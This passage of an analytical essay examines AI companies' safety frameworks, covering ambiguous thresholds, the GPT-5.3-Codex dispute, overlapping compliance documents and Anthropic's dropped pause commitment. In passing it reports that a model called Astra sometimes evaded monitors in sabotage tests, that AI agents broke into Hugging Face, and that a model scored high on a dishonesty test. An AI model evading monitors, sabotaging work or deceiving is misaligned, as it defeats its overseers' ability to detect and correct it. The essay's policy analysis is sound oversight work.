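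On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. Under a default like Anthropic's, Astra would have been treated as Critical from that day, and the halt would have applied until OpenAI produced a standard. OpenAI's framework does call for extra safeguards during development when the company forecasts that a model will reach Critical, but the halt applies only once the model reaches the threshold. OpenAI could therefore leave the question open for the 25 days up to 1 September while some of Astra's training continued.

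Engineers in other industries have long used something similar, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now wants to move towards safety cases for training runs, although it calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Even a rough safety case would help with prospectivity if OpenAI committed to the form of the argument, named the person who must accept it, and agreed to stop the run if there was no acceptable argument.

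A rule that specifies the kind of evidence required still leaves a lot of room for lenient judgement. Anthropic did not say how many hours its testers must spend trying to defeat an ASL-3 safeguard, or what result would count as a failure. Its CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case for the safeguard was good enough. An executive under pressure to launch could accept a weak argument without breaking the rules.

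A company can also amend the default when a model gets close, as Anthropic amended its insider rule. To prevent this, a company could promise that any looser rule will apply only to models whose testing begins after it publishes the change. It needs to be able to tighten a rule at once, and OpenAI already has a fast-track procedure for risks that develop suddenly, but loosening a rule is seldom so urgent. Under such a promise, Anthropic could still have narrowed its insider rule in May 2025, but the first ASL-3 model would have had to meet the old one.

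## Clarity: can a reader tell when a duty has been triggered?

A company can fix a rule years before a model exists and still decide the case afterwards, if the wording leaves it free to choose what the rule meant. A clear framework lets informed readers with the same evidence mostly agree on whether a duty has begun. Wording can fall short of this in three ways, and each needs a different repair:

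- Ambiguous wording has two or more distinct meanings. A driver who reads "No parking on Sundays and public holidays after 6 p.m." can't tell whether parking is allowed on a Sunday morning. The council can solve the problem by rewriting the sign.
- Vague wording has one meaning but no sharp edge. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold when it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to make a known weapon. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. A number or some worked examples would help.
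- Open discretion leaves the condition to whoever decides. OpenAI will work with outside testers "if we deem that a deployment warrants" it and such testing is feasible. Readers understand these words perfectly well, but can't predict what OpenAI will do. Rewording won't help unless OpenAI also limits the grounds on which it decides.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules, such as a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, and standards, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. A police officer can apply the speed limit without deciding what speed is safe, but applying the standard requires someone to decide what speed was reasonable given the road and the weather.

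The US Supreme Court has tried both a specific rule and a general standard for drivers at railway crossings. In 1927 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who can't otherwise be sure that no train is near must stop and get out to look. Seven years later Justice Benjamin Cardozo declined to apply this rule to a truck driver whose view was blocked, because getting out would often be futile: a train could arrive while the driver was walking back to his seat. The court went back to asking whether the driver had been reasonably careful.

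The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that lawmakers or judges settle what a rule requires before people act and what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to follow and apply, so they are most worthwhile for situations that come up often.

One argument for writing safety frameworks mostly as standards is that models seldom cross a threshold, and each one that does differs from the last. Legal standards become clearer with use because judges with no stake in the case apply them and publish reasons, which people and their lawyers can read later. But at OpenAI, the company's own leaders decide whether a model meets a threshold, and they publish as much of their reasoning as they choose.

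### What did OpenAI owe for GPT-5.3-Codex?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model to pass the scores OpenAI had set on all three of its main hacking tests. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but could not rule it out and would treat the model as High.

One duty that follows from High is to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale use inside the company. In the next column of the same table, which describes the harms it fears, OpenAI warns about models that could get past its technical controls, in a sentence that begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI uses "long-range autonomy" to mean the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without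 human direction.

The Midas Project, the watchdog that had challenged Google and xAI, read the duty as unconditional. It argued that OpenAI owed the safeguards because GPT-5.3-Codex counted as High, and it saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release. Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) that the group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53, which had been in force for a month.

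OpenAI replied that it owed these safeguards only for a model with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It had already made this point in a note in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that autonomy made no difference. It promised to make its "intended meaning" more explicit in future versions of the framework.

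The choice of reading matters because OpenAI conceded much of the rest. It had been monitoring its staff's use of models such as GPT-5.3-Codex for five months, but not in real time, and it acknowledged that this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way a Safeguards Report on internal use would require.

### Which reading fits the text better

The Midas Project's reading is more natural. OpenAI put the trigger, the feared harm and the duties in separate columns of its table, and mentioned autonomy only alongside the harm. Where it limited a duty in this row, it wrote the limit into the duty, for example by adding "for external deployment".

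A list elsewhere in the framework also supports this reading. OpenAI gives five claims it might use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and one is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". OpenAI would hardly need to offer that claim as a way of meeting the duty if the duty never arose for a model without autonomy. This is only weak evidence, because the list covers every kind of risk and long-range autonomy is narrower than autonomous capability.

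OpenAI's reading also has some support. It headed the column of duties "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard responds to a harm in the same row. The only harm in this row that calls for safeguards against misalignment is the one OpenAI linked to autonomy. Ten months before the dispute, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggers these safeguards, but added in a footnote that the trigger might also require long-range autonomy. The post calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy" on safety, so bias toward the company is unlikely to explain this doubt.

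Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and Zvi Mowshowitz agreed. They were right about which reading was better but wrong to deny that there was another. An engineer who looked up the duties for a High model would probably have read them as unconditional, though a careful one might have asked a colleague about the next column.

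In practice, the two readings differ mainly in what OpenAI has to prove. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could still have relied on the model's lack of autonomy, but it would have had to argue the point in a Safeguards Report, with evidence that satisfied the Safety Advisory Group. On OpenAI's reading, it owes no such argument unless it finds that the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI might have struggled to make that argument. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, and it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line.

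### A clarification that moved the problem

OpenAI's clarification replaced an ambiguous trigger with a vague one. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on the substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But the evidence in OpenAI's system card is mixed. The company described the results of its simulated network attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing centre, found the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.

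In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI had to apply the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, and it could not rule out a high level of autonomy either. OpenAI could answer that its framework never requires it to assume a high level of autonomy when it is unsure, and lists autonomy only as a subject for further research.

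That answer doesn't account for how much OpenAI's two definitions overlap. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating whole operations against reasonably defended targets, and OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. A model with that ability can more or less carry out a cyberattack without human direction, which is OpenAI's own example of long-range autonomy. The extra condition therefore matters mainly for models that reach High the other way, by finding and exploiting software flaws.

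After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune reported that experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented these safeguards.

### Exact numbers with an invisible baseline

A numerical threshold would have settled some of these arguments, but only if outsiders could check the number. Anthropic uses a number in its threshold for automated AI research, which a model can cross if AI progress reaches double its baseline rate. Anthropic explains in a footnote what it means by "double".

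Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use 3 times as much computing power, and better algorithms make that power go 3 times as far. The gains multiply, so the effective scale of AI grows 9-fold. A second ordinary year would multiply it by 9 again. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so the yearly gain rises from 9-fold to 9 × 9, or 81-fold. (Simply doubling the 9 would give 18, which is much less than two years of progress.)

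Anyone can check this arithmetic, but the result depends on the 9. Anthropic requires progress to be double each of two rates. The first is the fastest rate it has observed, over at least three generations of models, without a significant contribution from AI. The second is the rate it would expect today without such a contribution. Nobody can observe this second rate because it is hypothetical, so Anthropic has to estimate it, and outsiders lack most of the internal data it would use.

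Doubling the rate squares the yearly gain, so a small disagreement about the baseline becomes a large one about the threshold. A 9-fold baseline gives a threshold of 81-fold, while a 12-fold baseline gives 144-fold. A 100-fold gain in a year would cross the first threshold but fall well short of the second. Anthropic offers the 9 only as an example and does not state its actual baseline in the policy. In March 2025 it had put the usual growth at 35-fold a year.

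Even an undisputed doubling would not be enough to trigger the duty, because Anthropic attaches further conditions. The company conceded in July 2026 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is easier to apply. A model can reach it by producing an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. People may disagree about which improvements are that large, but they can compare the new pace with past progress. xAI's limit on dishonest answers was clearer still, because xAI used a public test. Critics could see from the model card alone that the reported rate of 71.9% was above the limit of half.

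Elsewhere in its policy, Anthropic avoids numbers. It recommends that developers whose models have passed certain thresholds "make a strong argument" that, for instance, their AI systems won't commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic prefers this to listing controls for future models, an approach it found "overly rigid". It admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

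"Strong" is a very vague word, but outsiders may find this standard easier to use than the 81-fold test. If a company publishes its argument, an expert can find the weak step and explain what is wrong with it, much as METR did with Anthropic's August Risk Report. To dispute the doubling, an expert has to estimate how fast research would go under hypothetical conditions.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

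OpenAI and Anthropic still write more specific frameworks than most of their competitors. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, later revised), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The four equally weighted groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them and who oversees the work. The researchers scored each company from 0 to 100% on each criterion and gave more weight to the criteria they thought most important. They marked companies down for wording such as "we may consider" where a rival had written "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored oversight, and two more checked the results. The researchers published quotations and reasons for all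 780 scores.

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best provision from any company on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could write much more specific frameworks by copying one another. Several of the findings bear directly on clarity:

| What the researchers looked for | What they found |
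|---|---|
| Numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less |
| A maximum acceptable level of risk that outsiders could verify | Every company scored below 25% |
| Numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1% | No company scored above 10% |
| Security measures to protect a model's weights | Amazon scored 74%, helped by details such as the encryption standards it uses |
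| Safeguards against misuse of released models | The best companies scored 40% |

Companies describe security more precisely than safeguards against misuse, perhaps because security teams can borrow established practices from the rest of the computer industry. But a lack of known methods doesn't explain all the vagueness. Google DeepMind once illustrated a threshold for accelerating AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, but in a later version it compared progress only with "historical rates".

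Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to establish whether it did what it promised. They thought the current frameworks worked better for helping a company learn than for holding it to account.

The overall scores don't measure clarity, because a company can lose points by leaving out a subject, and the researchers checked whether commitments were present, not whether they were well designed. They also scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten. Most of them worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. The findings on particular kinds of wording are more useful than the ranking, though a company could get credit in a tally of numerical thresholds for a test that outsiders can't apply, such as Anthropic's doubling test.

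### Do sharp thresholds invite gaming?

Companies have a reason to resist precise thresholds. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. If a company must delay any model that scores 50% on a test, its engineers may learn to produce models that score 49% and are just as dangerous. xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% for dishonesty, just under the company's limit, although a single score doesn't prove that anyone aimed for it.

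Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the policy put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the abilities in question. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

But vague thresholds don't remove this pressure, because a company that would lose months by crossing a threshold will want to find that it hasn't, however it defined the threshold. To avoid crossing a numerical limit, it has to change the model, the test or the rule, and outsiders have some chance of noticing. If the threshold is vague, it can interpret "meaningful" in its own favor, and may do so in good faith.

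OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex suggests a better way to use test scores. Once the model had passed all three of the company's hacking tests, OpenAI treated it as having High cyber capability because it could no longer rule that out. The company does not think that passing proves a model is High, since the tests leave out active defenders and much of the clutter of real networks. A company could still avoid the High classification by making sure that its models failed one of the tests.

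Tax law has had to deal with the same trick. Britain has thousands of detailed tax rules, and since 2013 it has also had a general anti-abuse rule, which lets the authorities act against schemes that follow the letter of the law to defeat its purpose. A safety framework could also combine detailed rules with a general one. A score above the limit would trigger the duty automatically, and executives could not waive it. They could also impose the duty on a model that scored below the limit if other evidence showed it was dangerous. This would cause some false alarms, and a company that found a test misleading would have to change the rule for future models instead of ignoring the result.

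### Reading doubtful words against the company that wrote them

Under the contract-law maxim *contra proferentem*, if a term has two reasonable meanings, a court prefers the one that is worse for the party that wrote it. Courts often apply the maxim against insurance companies, whose customers usually have to accept a printed policy as it stands. The insurer could have written more clearly and would otherwise profit from the ambiguity.

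The same reasoning fits OpenAI's framework quite well. OpenAI wrote the table alone, could have corrected it at any time, and benefited from the ambiguity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Interpreting the row against OpenAI would have had the same effect, because OpenAI would have had to put the safeguards in place or amend the text before releasing the model.

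The case for the maxim rests on who controlled the wording and who relied on it, so it matters less than it seems that a framework is not a contract and that the public paid nothing for OpenAI's promise. Courts also treat the maxim as a last resort, for when they can't work out what the parties meant. OpenAI has stated what it meant, but it did so in the document that accompanied the model's release. A court interpreting a fire insurance policy would not give much weight to an intention that the insurer first stated after a fire.

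American administrative law is a more favourable comparison for OpenAI, because courts sometimes defer to a government agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), however, the Supreme Court limited this deference to regulations that remain ambiguous after careful study. It also required the reading to reflect the agency's considered judgement rather than a position convenient for the dispute at hand. OpenAI's reading might pass the first test, but its timing would count against it on the second.

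A more serious worry is that the maxim could weaken future commitments. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI broke its framework, but also observed that enforcing it would punish the company for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. Companies that expect a strict reading may promise less. They may also replace ambiguous duties with open discretion, which the maxim doesn't apply to, because a phrase like "if we deem" has only one meaning.

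A company can adopt the maxim without waiting for a court by stating in its framework that, when the wording of a duty is in doubt, staff must follow the more protective reading until the company publishes an amendment. OpenAI instead promised a clearer version later. It does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, so the row for High cybersecurity capability can still be read both ways.

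## Consistency: what happens when one company has two rule books?

A company that publishes two sets of rules can leave people unsure what it has promised, even if each rule is clear. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had two sets since December 2025. Each has an older, voluntary safety framework and a newer document that it wrote to satisfy the law.

Two rules contradict each other when nobody can obey both, which happens less often than people think. If a haulage firm tells its drivers to stay below 60 miles an hour on roads where the law allows 70, the two limits overlap, but a driver doing 55 obeys both. The firm's rule on tying down loads doesn't contradict the speed limits either, because it covers a different subject. The firm's rules would contradict each other if, for example, it also required drivers to average 65 on the same roads.

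Overlapping rules can still weaken accountability. Suppose a firm limits its drivers to 60 where the law allows 70. A driver doing 68 has broken the firm's rule but not the law. If the firm advertises its own limit to customers but cites the legal one whenever somebody complains, the lower limit protects nobody. An AI company can do this even more easily because it writes both documents.

### Anthropic's policy and its compliance framework

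Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. In its announcement, Anthropic said the framework covered cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic's overview of its voluntary commitments (2026), updated in July, adds harmful manipulation to the list.

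The Responsible Scaling Policy now has thresholds in only three areas: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the February 2026 rewrite removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect these risks to lead to a catastrophe. The two documents differ here in scope, since staff can assess a model's effect on research under the Responsible Scaling Policy and its hacking ability under the other document.

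The word "catastrophic" is more likely to mislead readers. SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for much larger harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". In a footnote, the company says it uses the phrase in its plain sense and addresses legal definitions in separate documents. If someone used a model to kill 300 people with a chemical weapon, California law would count this as a catastrophe, but Anthropic's policy might not. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports under the voluntary policy, so if it calls catastrophic risk low in one of them, readers can't assume it is using SB 53's threshold.

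The voluntary policy specifies the safeguards required at some thresholds. Once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic must maintain its ASL-3 protections or improve on them. These include classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it used for this purpose, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. Anthropic makes this commitment whatever its rivals do. The compliance framework, by contrast, defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, according to Gallagher.

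Yet Anthropic has designated the compliance framework as its framework under the law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Gallagher charges that Anthropic has put its detailed commitments in a document that nobody can enforce, and vague ones in the document that binds it. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

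If Anthropic replaced its classifiers with weaker ones that let through more questions about nerve agents, anyone could show that it had broken the voluntary policy. But if Gallagher describes the compliance framework correctly, California would have trouble finding a sentence in it that Anthropic had violated.

Anthropic had encouraged people to expect more. When it endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalise practices it already followed, and it listed publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy first. In December it said the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning "these commitments" as models improved or competition grew. It was referring to transparency practices, but a reader could easily have thought it was promising that the law would protect every safeguard in the policy. Two months later Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause development if it could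 not meet its own safety standards, and published an explanation.

Anthropic says it keeps two documents because the voluntary policy should reflect what it believes best practice should be, even where this "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what the law requires. It also wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it considers most serious. This is a good reason not to merge the documents completely, because if Anthropic could be fined for missing any ambitious goal in the policy, its lawyers would advise it to set fewer of them.

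The reason is weaker for the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic already has in place and has promised to keep regardless of what other companies do. Anthropic would give up little flexibility by writing them into the compliance framework as well.

None of these differences is a contradiction, because Anthropic can obey both documents by following the stricter one on each point. The problem is that it can also show the public the detailed document but answer to the state for the other one.

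### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the safety framework OpenAI maintains under the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI acknowledges that the document overlaps with its Preparedness Framework and says the two "together describe OpenAI's practices".

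| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from one incident |
| Types of risk | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
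| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1, 2 and 3, except for manipulation |
| Models | Any system that could plausibly reach a threshold | Models that meet the legal definitions, mainly those OpenAI has released |
| Who is responsible | The CEO or someone the CEO designates, with oversight by the board | One OpenAI company for California law and its Irish company for the EU code |
| Who handles changes | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | The legal department, with oversight by two boards for material changes |

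OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, then included harmful manipulation, such as election interference, in its new framework thirteen months later. This is a difference in scope rather than a contradiction, because the Preparedness Framework does not forbid work on manipulation. The change is also limited. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no tiers for it, and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before. But OpenAI also says in the new framework that it reviews the risk tiers "for each systemic risk category" before accepting any remaining risk, which is awkward because manipulation has no tiers.

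Loss of control is a more substantial addition. A model reaches Tier 2 if it broadly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. The Preparedness Framework has no capability threshold for evading monitors. OpenAI has reason to want one, since Astra could sometimes evade them in sabotage tests. But the new framework specifies no safeguards for Tier 2 models.

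### The same thresholds without the duties

In cybersecurity, the description of Tier 2 closely follows that of High in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 matches Critical almost word for word. OpenAI did not copy the duties attached to High and Critical. The new framework says only that OpenAI implements "appropriate safety mitigations" tailored to the model and its release, and lists some general security measures without connecting them to the tiers.

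The difference matters most at the highest risk level, because the new framework has no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's halt at Critical. A model "may be approved for continued development" if the remaining risk is acceptable. If OpenAI had a Tier 3 model and judged the risk acceptable, but had not yet specified protections to a Critical standard, it would have to stop development under the Preparedness Framework but could continue under the new one.

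This is the closest the two documents come to a contradiction. They don't strictly contradict each other, because one permits OpenAI to continue but doesn't require it to, so OpenAI could satisfy both by stopping. In the one case so far, OpenAI publicly used the stricter document, assessing Astra against the Critical threshold and discussing the pause in those terms. But the newer framework doesn't require OpenAI to do the same next time.

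The new document may also have made complaints harder to bring. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex treated a breach of the Preparedness Framework as a breach of SB 53. Since May 2026, OpenAI has identified a different document as its framework under that law. That document contains no duty to have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, which someone making the same complaint today would need. They could argue that the two documents "together" describe OpenAI's practices, and that the newer one refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed.

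The newer document is more helpful to critics on another point. In it, OpenAI says that "out of an abundance of caution" it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. It did not do so with Astra in August 2026, so a critic could accuse it of abandoning its own practice. OpenAI could answer that it was giving a past example rather than setting a rule, and that the document mainly covers released models, while Astra was unreleased. In each of these disputes, OpenAI can give a reasonable answer from one document or the other, which makes OpenAI difficult to question.

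OpenAI wrote the High and Critical thresholds to identify models that could contribute to thousands of deaths. It then used nearly the same descriptions in another framework, which is concerned with incidents that kill more than 50 people. It added a lower tier, but for cybersecurity this tier begins with help no better than what is publicly available, so it does little to identify dangerous models. OpenAI has not explained why the same thresholds suit such different amounts of harm.

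### Two boards and two ways to amend

Mostly the same people make decisions under both of OpenAI's frameworks, but the newer one gives the board of OpenAI Ireland oversight of risk for EU purposes. It does not specify whether that board can block a release that the CEO has approved. If the board and the CEO disagreed, OpenAI could release the model everywhere except the EU, so even then staff would not necessarily face conflicting orders.

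The amendment procedures are more likely to produce a real contradiction. Several senior officials can propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the legal department decides which updates it needs. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board. OpenAI must also publish a change log and its reasons within 30 days. It made no such promise for the Preparedness Framework, and its 2025 change log for that document was incomplete.

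OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. If it changes the definition of Critical and the lawyers do not update Tier 3, a model could reach the top level in one document but not the other. Staff could then face different tests for the same danger, with a different official in charge of each.

Neither document has a clause saying which one prevails. OpenAI has called the older one its "foundation", which suggests that it takes precedence. But that description comes from a blog post and does not settle what staff should do if the two differ.

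### Precedence clauses and shared definitions

Lawyers have three traditional maxims for conflicting rules: a later rule displaces an earlier one, a specific rule displaces a general one, and a rule with higher authority displaces one with less. They don't help much with OpenAI's halt on development. The *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the halt, is more specific, but the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which omits it, is later and arguably has more authority because of its link to legislation.

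People who draft commercial contracts avoid this problem with a precedence clause, which might state that the main agreement prevails over its schedules. An AI company could state in its safety framework that when two of its documents apply to the same model, staff must follow the more protective requirement, and that permission in one document never cancels a duty in the other. OpenAI needs the second rule because its newer framework permits what the older one forbids.

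The direction of the clause matters too. Anthropic already does something similar in a footnote to its policy, where it tells readers to treat a table of planned safeguards as an overview and not as a source of separate plans. In the table, Anthropic says it "will" complete ambitious research projects on security once its models can automate research. The footnote reduces this apparent promise to a goal, because the projects also appear in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company says "are not hard commitments".

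Even a good clause would leave some hard cases. If one document required a company to publish a security flaw and the other required secrecy, people could reasonably disagree about which rule was more protective. The company could name an official to decide such cases and publish the decision as soon as it was safe.

Shared definitions would take even less work. OpenAI could state in one line that Tier 2 in cybersecurity means High and Tier 3 means Critical, and that a change to one definition changes the other. Anthropic could keep its two levels of harm but use "catastrophic" for only one.

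A company could also write a single document and mark which parts the law requires. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) does this with a key that separates passages based on the EU code, passages based on SB 53 and everything else. METR doesn't recommend the draft as an ideal framework and warns that it may not fully comply with either set of rules, but the draft shows that one document can serve several purposes and still make clear which commitments are voluntary.

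Companies may resist putting a precedence clause in the document they use for legal compliance. If OpenAI promised in that document to follow the Preparedness Framework wherever it is stricter, a breach of the voluntary framework might become a breach of the legal one, with a possible fine. OpenAI could probably avoid this by putting the clause only in the Preparedness Framework. Staff and outsiders would then know which rule applies, but the clause would not give anyone the power to enforce that rule.

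## Possibility of compliance: can one company promise to stop alone?

When King Rex ordered his subjects to appear before the throne within ten seconds, they understood the command but could not obey it. Fuller thought that officials enforcing such a rule must either punish people for failing to do the impossible or ignore violations and teach everyone that the rules don't matter. He contrasted lawmakers with teachers, who may reasonably ask pupils for more than they can manage, because a teacher can still praise what the pupils achieve when they fall short.

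A safety framework fails this test if the company promises something it can't do on its own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave more or less this reason for withdrawing the central promise of its policy, which was to hold back any model whose risks it could not reduce to an acceptable level.

### Impossible, expensive or unwise

Suppose a swimming pool has a rule that nobody may swim without a lifeguard on duty. If the manager can't find a lifeguard, she can still obey the rule by closing the pool, even if closing costs her a week's takings, and even if it is unwise because the children go off to swim in the river instead.

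Anthropic's old promise likewise required the company either to apply adequate safeguards or to refrain from training and releasing the model. Even if the safeguards had proved impossible, the company could always have complied by refraining.

Courts also distinguish between promises that are impossible to keep and promises that are only expensive to keep. After the Suez Canal closed in 1956, a company that had agreed to ship Sudanese groundnuts to Hamburg argued that the closure had released it from the contract. The House of Lords disagreed, because a ship could still go round the Cape of Good Hope, though the route was more than twice as long. The distinction matters less when keeping the promise would ruin the company, as a pause of several years might ruin one that depends on selling access to its latest models.

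### What Anthropic removed

In version 2.2 of its policy, in force until February 2026, Anthropic called the whole document "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. As a last resort, if it could not meet its ASL-3 standard for a model, the company would delete the weights or replace the released model with a less capable one. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until it met the security standard. It promised to warn people inside the company that such pauses might happen and to rehearse for them.

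Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund trace this exception back to the 2023 version, which applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe through recklessness. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024.

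Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, has said that many people thought the policy was a more binding promise than it was, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Anthropic added to the confusion in version 3.0 by writing that the old policy had applied "without regard to" whether other developers did the same, which the footnote contradicts.

Version 3.0 removes the commitment, the exception, and the steps for pausing training and deleting weights. Anthropic also stopped requiring itself to protect its most capable models against theft by governments, but it kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

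### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now recommends to the whole industry much of what it used to require of itself. For example, it thinks developers should have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can automate AI research. SL4 is the second-highest level on a scale from the American research organisation RAND, and Williams and Freund describe it as protection against state-level thieves. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

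Anthropic sets out its own plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and publicly grades itself on the goals. One of its first goals was to develop a way of attacking its own safeguards that works better than the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Another was to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for misconduct by staff or models. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. In Fuller's terms, the company has moved here from the role of lawmaker to that of teacher.

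The new Risk Reports matter because Anthropic can now go ahead with a model it considers dangerous. If it concludes that the risk from the industry as a whole is high, and justifies continuing partly by comparison with its rivals, it must set out what it knows about their models and safeguards, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This is a real check, but Anthropic's old duty to invest significantly in lobbying is now a duty to report whatever lobbying it has done.

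Finally, Anthropic made some commitments that depend on its competitors:

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, and it has one or is about to | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
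| It has strong evidence that a rival uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for the same cost or less | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

Because "highly capable" refers only to automated AI research, Anthropic has no duty to delay a model that could help design a new pathogen but could not automate AI research.

The table also leaves out the situation Anthropic fears most, in which a careless rival is close behind. It doesn't cover cases where Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are, either, and the company concedes that it often won't know. Anthropic has since added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but this commits it only to considering a pause.

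### The argument against pausing alone

The case that Anthropic and Karnofsky make for the change can be set out in steps:

1. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
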